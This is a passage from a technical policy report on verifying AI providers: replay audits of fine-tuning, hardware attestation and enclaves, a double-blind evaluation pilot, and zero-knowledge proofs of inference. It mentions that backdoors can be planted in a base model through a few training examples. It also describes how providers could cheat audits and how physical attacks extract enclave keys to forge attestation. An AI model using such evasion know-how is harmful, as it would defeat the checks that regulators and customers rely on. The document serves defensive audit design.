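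In one trial, the auditor drew ten steps at random from a 100-step run containing three planted faults. The eighth check exposed a false report. By then, the audit had taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

They also tried using the provider's own reports of error and weight changes to choose which steps to check. This cut the audit time by 49% to 67% when the provider cheated by making the adjustments four times as large. When the provider skipped updates, which barely showed in the reports, the audit took 38% longer than one with random checks. The researchers knew how the provider was cheating when they set the number of checks, but a real auditor would not. Choosing steps at random is probably the safer default.

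Su and colleagues keep a tolerance, so that provider and auditor can use different chips, but they compare gradients instead of weights. Small deviations are easier to detect in the gradients, because later operations can mask them in the weights. The scheme added 14.3% to the computation and caught every attack in their tests. The provider needed to save its state only once every 2,000 steps instead of at every step, which cut storage about 2,000-fold. The scheme does not cover tampering with the optimizer's state. It also relies on a committee with an honest majority and on a deposit that a dishonest provider would lose, so a regulator would have to replace these with its own inspectors and fines.

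The checker could also imitate the provider's chips exactly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, down to the last bit. To reproduce these multiplications, the checker only needs to know which chip the provider used. AFTUNE needs a tolerance largely because training runs on graphics chips and the enclave's checks do not, so this technique could in principle remove the tolerance without slowing the provider down. But the checker would also have to reproduce the model's other operations and the order in which the provider's software ran them.

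### The limits of a trusted base model

A hash of the base model identifies a file but does not show how the provider made it. If the base model contains a backdoor, or learned from data the provider never disclosed, the fine-tuned model will inherit the problem even if the fine-tuning run is perfectly verified. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a simple version, in which a developer trains on private data first and then on the declared data.

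Jin and colleagues reply that a provider that publishes the hash before it has a contract with a customer cannot have prepared an attack aimed at that customer. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital, but it does not help a regulator, who is concerned with what the provider has put into a model that everyone uses.

The complete solution is to verify the run from its random starting weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, did this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They published all the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on a single computer, including some Apple machines, and get exactly the same result. No single person could repeat the whole run, so they ask many volunteers to check a few steps each. They aim to have every step checked because a few training examples can be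 enough to plant a backdoor, and spot checks could easily miss them.

Training OPEN-1B took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors and ran about five times slower than it would have with standard software. OPEN-1B was trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower as a result. No frontier developer is likely to accept a fivefold slowdown on its largest run. A regulator could more realistically require the provider to file a hash of the model at the end of its initial training, have evaluators test that version, and audit the fine-tuning from there. The evidence would then cover only the later stages, and any report based on it should state that limit.

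### When the provider owns the data

AFTUNE's customer hashes the examples independently, but nobody outside the company can do this when a provider fine-tunes its own model. A regulator could partly make up for this by requiring the provider to file hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the settings before the run begins. If the provider filed them afterwards, it could choose a harmless dataset and try to forge a run to match.

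Developers try many settings before they find one they like, which makes it hard to file a plan in advance. Nguyen and colleagues let researchers experiment freely and file a plan only for a run they want verified, and a permanent ledger keeps every plan and its verdict. Under this rule, a provider would have to file before each serious attempt or retrain the model it had chosen. Most providers would probably file often, because filing a few hashes takes much less compute than retraining.

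Even then, replay shows only that the provider used the data it filed. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the provider commits to using harmful data. Someone still has to inspect the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that fully checking training data often requires more access than current disclosure rules provide. The European Commission could try to obtain that access with an Article 91 request.

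Confidentiality needs also change when the auditor is a regulator instead of a customer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers how a regulator could check training records, and expects that developers would refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. AFTUNE suits a regulator that has no right to see the weights or does not want responsibility for securing them, but the regulator must trust an enclave in a machine that the provider controls. A regulator with legal access to the weights could replay the steps openly, as in ReplayAudit, perhaps on a disconnected computer that both sides trust, as Choi and colleagues suggest. Zero-knowledge systems such as VeriLoRA would avoid disclosing the weights but require much more computation.

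Storage is another obstacle, because few providers would keep 100 terabytes per run for a year in case a regulator became suspicious. After each pass through the data, Nguyen and colleagues draw the segments to be checked, keep those and delete the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The provider must not be able to tell when the last segment has been drawn, or it could cheat undetected for the rest of the run.

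It is also uncertain whether these methods would work at frontier scale. The largest language models in the AFTUNE and ReplayAudit experiments had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and frontier training is spread across many more chips.

### Reinforcement learning

Providers also fine-tune models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes higher-rated answers more likely. Because the model generates the data during training, there is no finished dataset to hash at the start. For this reason, Choi and colleagues excluded reinforcement learning from their scheme. According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), developers typically discard the answers after each round of updates, so an auditor who arrived later would have nothing to replay.

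*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a small but typical run. At each of 30 steps, the model wrote five answers to each of 128 prompts, for a total of 19,200 answers. A program scored each answer 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. To audit one step, a checker would have to confirm that the version of the model at that step wrote the answers, that the scores were right, and that training on those answers and scores produced the new weights.

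AFTUNE's replay could in principle check the update. Checking which model generated the answers is the same problem as checking inference, except that one program usually generates the answers and another trains the model. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) reports that the two programs can produce different numerical results even when the model and data are the same. A provider could also generate many answers and keep only those that push the model in the direction the provider prefers. Preventing this would require the provider to commit to the random seeds in advance and log every answer, including those it discarded.

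The scores are easy to check when a fixed rule produces them, as in that run. Many developers instead use a second model trained to imitate human preferences. The auditor would then need that model's hash, and probably evidence of how the provider trained it. If the model being trained uses live websites or other outside software, the auditor can't repeat those interactions exactly and has to rely on the provider's recording of them.

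The experiments with AFTUNE and ReplayAudit covered only training on fixed examples, so requiring full replay of reinforcement learning would be premature. A regulator could still require providers to keep the prompts, answers, scores and seeds, and to file a hash after every step. Text takes far less space than activations. At 2,000 tokens each, all 19,200 answers would fit in well under a gigabyte.

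## Using secure hardware to attest what ran

An auditor who recomputes an answer or replays a training step needs the provider's records and must repeat part of the work. Attestation by a secure enclave can instead produce evidence while the model is running. AFTUNE uses an enclave only to replay sampled blocks, whereas attested serving runs the whole model inside the enclave.

This evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. This is a particular problem for AI audits because the audited company often controls the machines.

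### From start-up to the key for the weights

Intel and AMD make server processors that can run an encrypted virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's operator cannot read. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's recent graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in a large model, have a matching confidential mode. The process described below combines two sources. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the processor proves what it has loaded, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds the step that unlocks the weights.

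1. During manufacture, the chip's maker burns secret numbers into it. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware and operating system up to the program that serves the model.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
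4. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or an automated service, sends a random number that nobody has used before. This is the challenge.
5. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the challenge and the enclave's temporary public key.
6. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
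7. If everything matches, a key broker (a server that holds the key to the encrypted weights) sends that key to the enclave, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The hashes in step 2 are called measurements. A common way to combine them is to fold each layer into a running value M:

M_new = H(M_old followed by H(layer)),

where H is the hash function. A toy version shows why this works. Replace the hash with "multiply the old value by 10, add the layer's number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97". Starting from 0, layers numbered 12, 45 and 7 give 12, then 68, then 8. If someone changes the 45 to 46, the final value is 18. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to choose later layers that bring the value back to the expected one.

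A matching measurement shows only that the machine loaded a particular program. To know what that program does, the auditor needs its source code and a way to compile it that always produces the same file (a reproducible build). Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch.

The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD do not publish the source code of their chips' internal software. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer for these layers, but can require a minimum version. Every user of the hardware gets the same internal software, so a machine's operator cannot alter it to target one customer.

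### Linking a machine's report to an answer

A report on the software does not necessarily identify the model. Servers often load weights as data after start-up, so the measurements may cover the serving program but not the weights. The approved program can hash the weights itself and stop unless the hash matches the provider's registered commitment. An auditor should look for that check in the code. Releasing a decryption key cannot replace the check if the provider runs the key broker, because the provider could use the same procedure to unlock a different model.

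The temporary public key in the report can tie the machine to a particular request. The hospital's software would check the report and encrypt the patient's notes with that key. Only the enclave could read them, so the provider could not divert the request to a cheaper server. The enclave could sign the answer together with a hash of the request, giving the hospital a receipt to show an auditor.

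Hardware attestation would be much stronger evidence than the statistical tests, because it supports a claim about which model produced a particular answer. A customer who checks every receipt does not have to estimate how often the provider substitutes another model. But the customer needs checking software from someone other than the provider, or at least software that others have inspected.

The approved program could still pass the request to an older model, as the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 sometimes do. If such a service were attested, the approved code would have to include the routing rules, and the older model would need its own registered hash.

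An auditor learns less from reports on machines than from receipts for answers. If a provider has 10,000 servers and produces valid reports for 9,000 of them, the auditor can't tell from those reports what the other 1,000 are running.

### Faults that a valid report can hide

Attestation confirms that the machine loaded the approved code, even if that code contains mistakes. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its design does not cover. Some of these vulnerabilities are easy to overlook. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed its report. They recommend an operating system with the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled, and applications that cannot send data out freely.

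A report also describes the software as it was when the machine loaded it, so an attacker who exploits a flaw an hour later may leave the measurements unchanged. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft on this problem from the research organisation MITRE, says its working group formed because the industry had no standard approach to repeated checks. MITRE invited comments on the draft until the end of August 2026. Until a standard exists, a regulator would have to specify how often a machine must produce a fresh report and what should trigger an extra one.

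A valid report also does not show that anyone has tested how the model behaves. And because the operator can switch the machine off, a provider could end an audit that was going badly, although the auditor would know it had done so.

### What confidential mode costs

The slowdown in confidential mode comes mostly from encrypting data passing between chips, because the GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by running the same work with confidential mode on and off, using one server with eight B200s, a recent Nvidia GPU. Both work at Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but they also report the configurations that performed badly.

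Researchers found that using secure hardware added about 12 microseconds to every command from the processor to the GPU. One popular serving program issued about 185 commands for each step of output, so a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds took roughly 2.2 milliseconds longer, and throughput fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by using CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence of commands once and replay it with a single instruction.

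Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested an older GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* and found larger slowdowns than one would expect from Nvidia's figures. Compared with non-confidential inference, throughput fell by 15.0% for one model and 17.5% for another. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential rate. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. The paper does not isolate the cause, so better software might recover some of the lost speed.

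*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by the enclave company Tinfoil, reports results for a much larger model, GLM-5.1. It has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight H200 GPUs.

| Hardware and work | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, two smaller models | 15% to 17.5% less output | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | 34% to 39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
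| One B200, patched software | Under 1% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight H200s, 744-billion-parameter model | 6.7% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

Software affects the slowdown from confidential mode more than the number of GPUs does, at least within one machine. On a single B200, the standard version of one serving program produced over a third less output because confidential mode stopped it from copying out one token while calculating the next. Asad and Grunseid's patches removed almost all of that loss but are not yet standard. Shorter answers can also increase the slowdown, which rose to about 14% on eight B200s when answers were only 256 tokens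 long.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. That seems achievable for a well-tuned service, but a provider that switched on confidential mode without changing its software could lose far more than 2%. If a provider objects that attestation slows its service too much, a regulator should ask for measurements of the provider's own workload with confidential mode on and off, and for the software settings used.

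An audit that examines the model's internal activity adds more overhead. When McCann-Sayles and Verma's partners attached a tool that copies out activations at every layer, the overhead for GLM-5.1 rose from 6.7% to 33.4%. The tool cannot work with CUDA graphs, so each step needs many more encrypted commands. The higher overhead is probably acceptable for an occasional audit, which does not have to keep up with customers' traffic.

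The overhead across many machines is much less certain. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this route on current hardware, so data must pass through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect. Newer equipment may help. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection inside the rack. Progress has been quick so far. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, still listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit.

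AFTUNE relies on recorded steps because training entirely inside an enclave without a GPU was far too slow. At an overhead of 10% to 13%, a provider could run a whole fine-tuning job in a GPU enclave if it fitted on one server. The approved program could hash the base model, the dataset and the finished weights, and sign all three hashes. That would support a process claim without 100 terabytes of records. However, the overhead rose to 24% with a faster 8-bit number format, and a frontier provider's own training runs need far more than one server.

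### Who already offers attested AI

Some commercial services already use attestation, mainly to protect customers' privacy. Tinfoil sells containers that run inside enclaves and give both sides cryptographic evidence of what ran. The GLM-5.1 experiment used these containers to test an audit design by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. In that design, the auditor supplies the test, the provider supplies the weights, and controls on outgoing data limit what the auditor can take away. The experiment showed that the method can handle a large model, but because GLM-5.1's weights are public, it did not show that a provider would trust the method with its secrets.

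Apple has offered a form of attested serving since 2024 through Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a customer's own device. The device sends data only to servers whose measurements match software Apple has listed in a public log. Apple designed this so that customers would not have to take its word on privacy, but a similar log of model hashes could support claims about a model's identity.

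Google uses enclaves for a narrower purpose, to analyse how people use its AI products. According to slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, its production system runs a model with 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. The slides describe models above 20 billion parameters as a significant challenge for that system and list confidential GPUs as future work.

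None of these examples gives a customer evidence that a provider's flagship proprietary model wrote a particular answer. The technology to provide that evidence on one server seems largely ready, but it still needs a provider willing to register its weights and apply the check to its public service.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

The closest attempt so far involved testing a model rather than serving it to users. Auditors who send secret test questions through a provider's API reveal them to the provider, which might then train on them, deliberately or by accident. Auditors could avoid this by running the model themselves, but providers rarely hand over weights. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

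*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the dataset were public, so nothing secret was at stake. The test ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using one H100. With everyone on a call, agreeing on the computation and completing it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

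In August 2026, Google DeepMind used the same approach with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated it separately. AVERI's executive director, Miles Brundage, led the work on AI Assurance Levels. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that manages approvals between the model's owner and its evaluators.

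| Party | What it supplied | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The weights, the serving software and the cloud enclave | The test prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI | The evaluation and grading, using unused prompts from the industry group MLCommons | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context | The weights |

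The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The evaluation ran in Google's Confidential Space, on a virtual machine with Intel's TDX and a single H100. Under the PySyft procedure, each side first requests a signed hash of the enclave's software. If their programs must fit together closely, the two sides can exchange mock versions of the model or test. They then upload their real code and secret files over encrypted connections, and each reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve. It sends the results only to the parties they agreed on,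 then shuts down. Whoever launched the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it.

Code is hard to review when it is a trade secret, so the scheme lets each side redact parts of its program, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list could include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. AVERI could then approve inference code it could not fully read, knowing that the code had no way to send the prompts out.

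The pilot did not achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's serving software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders also cannot reproduce Google's builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

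AVERI's assurance that Google could not read its prompts therefore depended partly on Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) emphasises keeping test questions from leaking into training, and for that purpose the arrangement is still a real improvement on a contract. It gives much less protection against a provider determined to see the questions. Trask and colleagues' report is also a joint account by Google, AVERI and their partners, though it discloses these limits.

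According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report. The partners published the method but no safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work, but it accepts free API use from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

The pilot's overhead figure, below 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and the pilot reports no measurement of its own. Wang and colleagues found a larger overhead on the same type of Google machine. This hardly matters for a short evaluation. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as the 2024 rehearsal suggested.

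### The tested copy and the public service

The pilot did not verify that the model in the enclave was the one Google serves to the public. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, and the technical report describes no comparison with the public service, such as matching hashes. AVERI could not see the weights, so it had to trust Google that they were the public model's. A provider that wanted a better result could have supplied a version with extra safety training.

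There is no sign that Google did this, and it would have had little to gain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family more than a year old and nobody published a score. The gap would matter much more if a licence or a product launch depended on the result.

Modest additions would make the pilot stronger. Before the evaluation, the provider would file a hash of its weights with the auditor. The approved program in the enclave would hash the file it received and include that hash in the signed result. This would tie the score to a registered model while keeping the weights secret. If the public servers also ran in enclaves, they could attest the same hash.

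If the public servers do not support attestation, the auditor could use statistical tests to compare their outputs with those of the enclave's copy. Without that copy, such tests of a proprietary model lack a trusted reference. The auditor should not reuse the secret test prompts for this comparison, because sending them to the public service would reveal them to the provider.

The European Commission could also use the arrangement. Hiding its prompts in an enclave would make it less dependent on a provider obeying an order to switch off tracking logs.

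### Formats for attested records

Auditors will need records that different tools can read. Several open formats for such records appeared in 2026, but they cover different parts of the problem and none is mature.

The Weight Custody Manifest covers weights that leave the provider's data centre. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed it for customers who want to run a proprietary model on servers they control. The model's builder signs a list of conditions. Before releasing the key to the weights, a broker checks the attestation report's certificates, signatures and freshness, and whether anyone has revoked the chip's credentials. The builder can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

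This reverses the usual arrangement, because the customer owns the machine and the provider worries about theft. If the hospital ran a model this way, the provider could not reroute requests without the hospital's help, and the hospital could keep its own records. Checking the weights' hash inside the enclave would complete the evidence of which model ran.

OPAQUE says it ran the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version has a quick demonstration that uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key in an ordinary program, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing the tests shows that the software follows the protocol, but a buyer would still need to test the actual hardware.

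TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) covers what happened while a system was running. The developer preview, PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), describes a signed record showing that an AI agent ran under a particular policy on verified hardware, along with the tools it used and the sensitivity of its data. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* names TRACE's developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. On 26 August, TII (2026) announced that the project was moving to the Linux Foundation so that no single company would control it. The record is useful to an auditor because it links a run to the rules in force at the time. That link could have helped to trace the changed settings behind the Claude Code complaints of early 2026.

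The IETF draft standard *AIR v1* (2026) defines a receipt that an enclave can issue each time a model runs. The current version covers only the main processor, and it expressly forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. Because the GPU does most of the computation in a large model, a receipt could look more complete to a regulator than it is. The auditor must obtain and check the GPU's report separately.

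Another draft, by Sharif, tries to link every step from training data to answers. It would attest the training data, sign the weights in both full-precision and rounded form, bind the signing key to a particular deployment, and sign each answer. The proposal is partly a response to API providers that silently substitute weaker models. Rounding changes the weights' hash, so signing both versions would let a provider register an honest change in precision before using it.

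A regulator could refer to one of these formats in guidance, but writing any of them into law would be premature. A safer rule would list the facts a record must contain, such as the hash of the weights, the software measurements, the GPU's report and the time, and let the provider choose the format.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

All these records depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly, and *Attestable Audits* mentions attacks that infer secrets indirectly, interfere with the running enclave, or give the processor false information about its memory. The proposed response is to revoke trust in versions with known flaws, which a verifier can do because the measurements include the firmware and the enclave's software.

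This works when the manufacturer can fix the flaw. In December 2024, researchers published BadRAM, an attack on AMD's enclaves that required access to the server's memory modules. AMD responded with firmware updates. The attacks of autumn 2025 were harder to counter. WireTap and Battering RAM defeated enclaves on servers with an older type of memory, and in October a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which worked on newer servers.

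TEE.fail is the most serious of these for auditors. The researchers recovered signing keys from fully updated machines, and with such a key they could produce reports that passed verification even though no enclave was protecting the work. They could also make a GPU workload appear protected when it was not. They needed physical access to the server, administrator rights and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop such physical attacks.

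That reply is reasonable for a cloud customer whose main concern is a remote intruder or a curious administrator. But auditors cannot detect an extracted key by checking signatures, because, as Help Net Security notes in its report on the Weight Custody Manifest, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or from one that an attacker has extracted. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

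### When the provider owns the machines

Trask and colleagues argue that the operator and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. The attacks of 2025 weaken that argument, because an operator with a stolen key needs no help from the manufacturer. A provider that runs its own data centre already has physical access, administrator rights and plenty of time.

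Providers able to extract a key might still choose not to. Extraction would involve several employees, any of whom might report it, which is a very large risk to take to save a few percent on computing. Attestation remains good evidence against accidental misrouting, unapproved changes by staff and interference by most outside intruders. It is weaker evidence when the company has a strong reason to deceive, such as hiding a dangerous model from a regulator.

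The two parties to a double-blind evaluation also face different risks. A remote auditor has no physical access it could use to steal the weights, but the provider could use its own access to read the auditor's prompts. If the prompts are very sensitive, as they might be in a test of biological or cyber capabilities, the auditor should insist on a machine located away from the provider.

A third party's data centre would be the simplest choice for an evaluation, and the PySyft procedure does not require the enclave to be on the provider's premises. Moving the thousands of servers behind a public service is less realistic, so there the regulator could ask for controls on the hardware itself. Apple photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers in high resolution before sealing them, checks them again when they reach the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the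 process. A regulator could require something similar, with its own inspector as the observer and surprise visits to check the seals.

The auditor should also keep a register of approved chips. Without one, the provider could use a key stolen from any genuine chip, even one bought second-hand, to sign for software that never ran on its servers. With a register, it would have to use a listed chip's key, and the auditor could look for implausible amounts of work signed with that key. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a server with eight GPUs generated about 5,700 tokens a second at the heaviest load. If a similar server appeared to have signed for 50,000 a second with a comparable model, other machines must have generated most of them.

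Auditors should check reports with their own software, or with software from a party independent of the provider, so that they don't rely on Google's verification service as the pilot did. They can also recompute a random sample of the signed answers with the registered weights. This can expose a cheaper model even if a stolen key makes its false receipts look valid, because its answers won't match the recomputed ones.

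## Proving a computation with zero-knowledge proofs

An attested receipt can be trusted only if the chip's signing key stays secret, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs no such key. The provider computes the proof from its weights and the recorded request. Anyone can then check it on an ordinary computer, even if the provider owns every machine used to produce it. The checker relies on mathematical assumptions, such as that it is hard to find two files with the same hash, and on the checking program having no serious bugs.

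The main obstacle is the computing power needed to produce a proof, but this requirement is falling quickly. In 2024, the largest language models with such proofs had about 13 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype released in November 2026 that handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

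### Turning a model into integer arithmetic

These proofs work on whole numbers, so the provider first converts the model's decimals. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.25 becomes 125. Their product is 4,625 at a scale of 10,000, which the model rounds to 46 at the original scale, or 0.46. The proof must also cover the rounding, by showing that 4,625 = 46 × 100 + 25 and that the remainder, 25, lies in the allowed range.

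The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime, as a clock does at 12. If the prime were 101, 4,625 and 80 would count as the same number, and a provider could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits every intermediate value so that no result the proof relies on can wrap around.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

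Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Freivalds' check, named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests this claim with a random vector, here r = (3, 10):

- B × r = (5×3 + 6×10, 7×3 + 8×10) = (75, 101)
- A × (75, 101) = (277, 629)
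- C × r = (19×3 + 22×10, 43×3 + 50×10) = (277, 629)

The last two lines agree, so C passes. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 639. With a prime of 2.1 billion, a wrong product passes a random check at most about once in 2.1 billion tries. Checking the product also takes far fewer multiplications than computing it in the usual way, about 50 million instead of 69 billion for two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

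Freivalds' check requires the checker to see the matrices, which include the secret weights. The sum-check protocol avoids this. Take the top-left entry of C, 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The line a(x) = 1 + x passes through the two numbers from A, since a(0) = 1 and a(1) = 2. The line b(x) = 5 + 2x does the same for B. The provider sends their product:

g(x) = a(x) × b(x) = 5 + 7x + 2x²

The checker first confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. It then picks a random x, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 275. It asks the provider for a(10) and b(10), with evidence that both values match the matrices the provider committed to earlier. The values are 11 and 25, and their product is 275, which matches g(10). A provider that claimed 20 instead of 19 would have to send a different curve, such as 5 + 8x + 2x², which gives 285 at x = 10. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than two points, so checking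 a random x almost always reveals a false claim.

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a row of 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds. Each layer's input then becomes the next claim to check, and the same method is repeated layer by layer back to the prompt.

A hash of everything the provider has sent so far can replace the live checker's random numbers. The provider could then keep trying false proofs, but Solberg puts the chance of one passing at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of any passing would be less than one in 500 billion.

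### Lookup tables and committed weights

Some steps, such as the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities, are awkward to express as sums and products. For these steps, the provider uses a public table of inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* uses tables with 65,536 entries, and its table for the exponential covers inputs from −8 to 8.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, give the formula for checking this. Suppose the table contains 11, 12 and 13, and the computation used 12, 12 and 13. The provider commits to how often it used each entry (0, 2 and 1). The checker then picks a random number, say 7, and adds it to every value:

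1/19 + 1/19 + 1/20 = 0/18 + 2/19 + 1/20

If the provider had used 15, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/22. Whatever counts the provider gave, the two sides would then be equal for only a few values of the random number.

A commitment to the weights ties all these checks to one model. FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to make, and customers download a 6.5 MB file. It covers roughly 16 million requests, because its method of hiding the weights only works for a limited number of uses. The provider then needs a new commitment, and a regulator would need evidence that the weights are the same. Sable's commitment has no such limit, but its proofs don't hide the weights.

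### What the checker learns

A complete proof shows that the committed model gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. Song notes that the proof does not establish which chip did the work. That hardly matters to a customer if the proof covers every token, because the answer is the one the registered model would have given. It may even help a regulator, because integer arithmetic gives the same result every time, so a provider that kept the prompt, settings, random seed and old weights could prove in October how it answered a request in August.

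The checker does not learn the weights or activations if the system is fully zero-knowledge. Without that protection, each proof reveals a few values, like the 11 and 25 above. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to work out the model's weights. Sable is therefore suitable for models with public weights, or for a small number of audits by someone the provider trusts.

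The model's structure is harder to hide. *NanoZK*'s layer-by-layer proofs let the checker count the layers. The provider still sees the prompt, but an auditor can check a *NanoZK* proof with only a commitment to the prompt. The hospital could have its summaries audited without giving the auditor the patient notes, although the auditor would see the summaries.

A regulator also has to check exactly what a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default policy checks only one token, the most probable next one after a given text, so a cheaper model could have written everything before it. An optional policy checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Neither policy checks the random draw that picks each token or detects whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable covers every token, the random draw and the rule for stopping.

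The software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. In a dispute, the regulator should probably use the Lean verifier.

### Costs from zkLLM to FlashProve

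zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system to prove inference for models of this size. Jin and colleagues, who designed AFTUNE, put its cost at up to about 15 minutes for one output token of a 13-billion-parameter model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, express the same cost as 0.39 seconds per token. The figures are compatible, because zkLLM proves a single pass over a text of 2,048 tokens, and each pass produces one new token.

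| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s for a 7-billion-parameter model | Xia and colleagues; Anchuri and colleagues |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | One GPU, projected | About 14 minutes | About 83 kB | About 6 minutes, or 30 s with 12 threads, projected | *NanoZK* |
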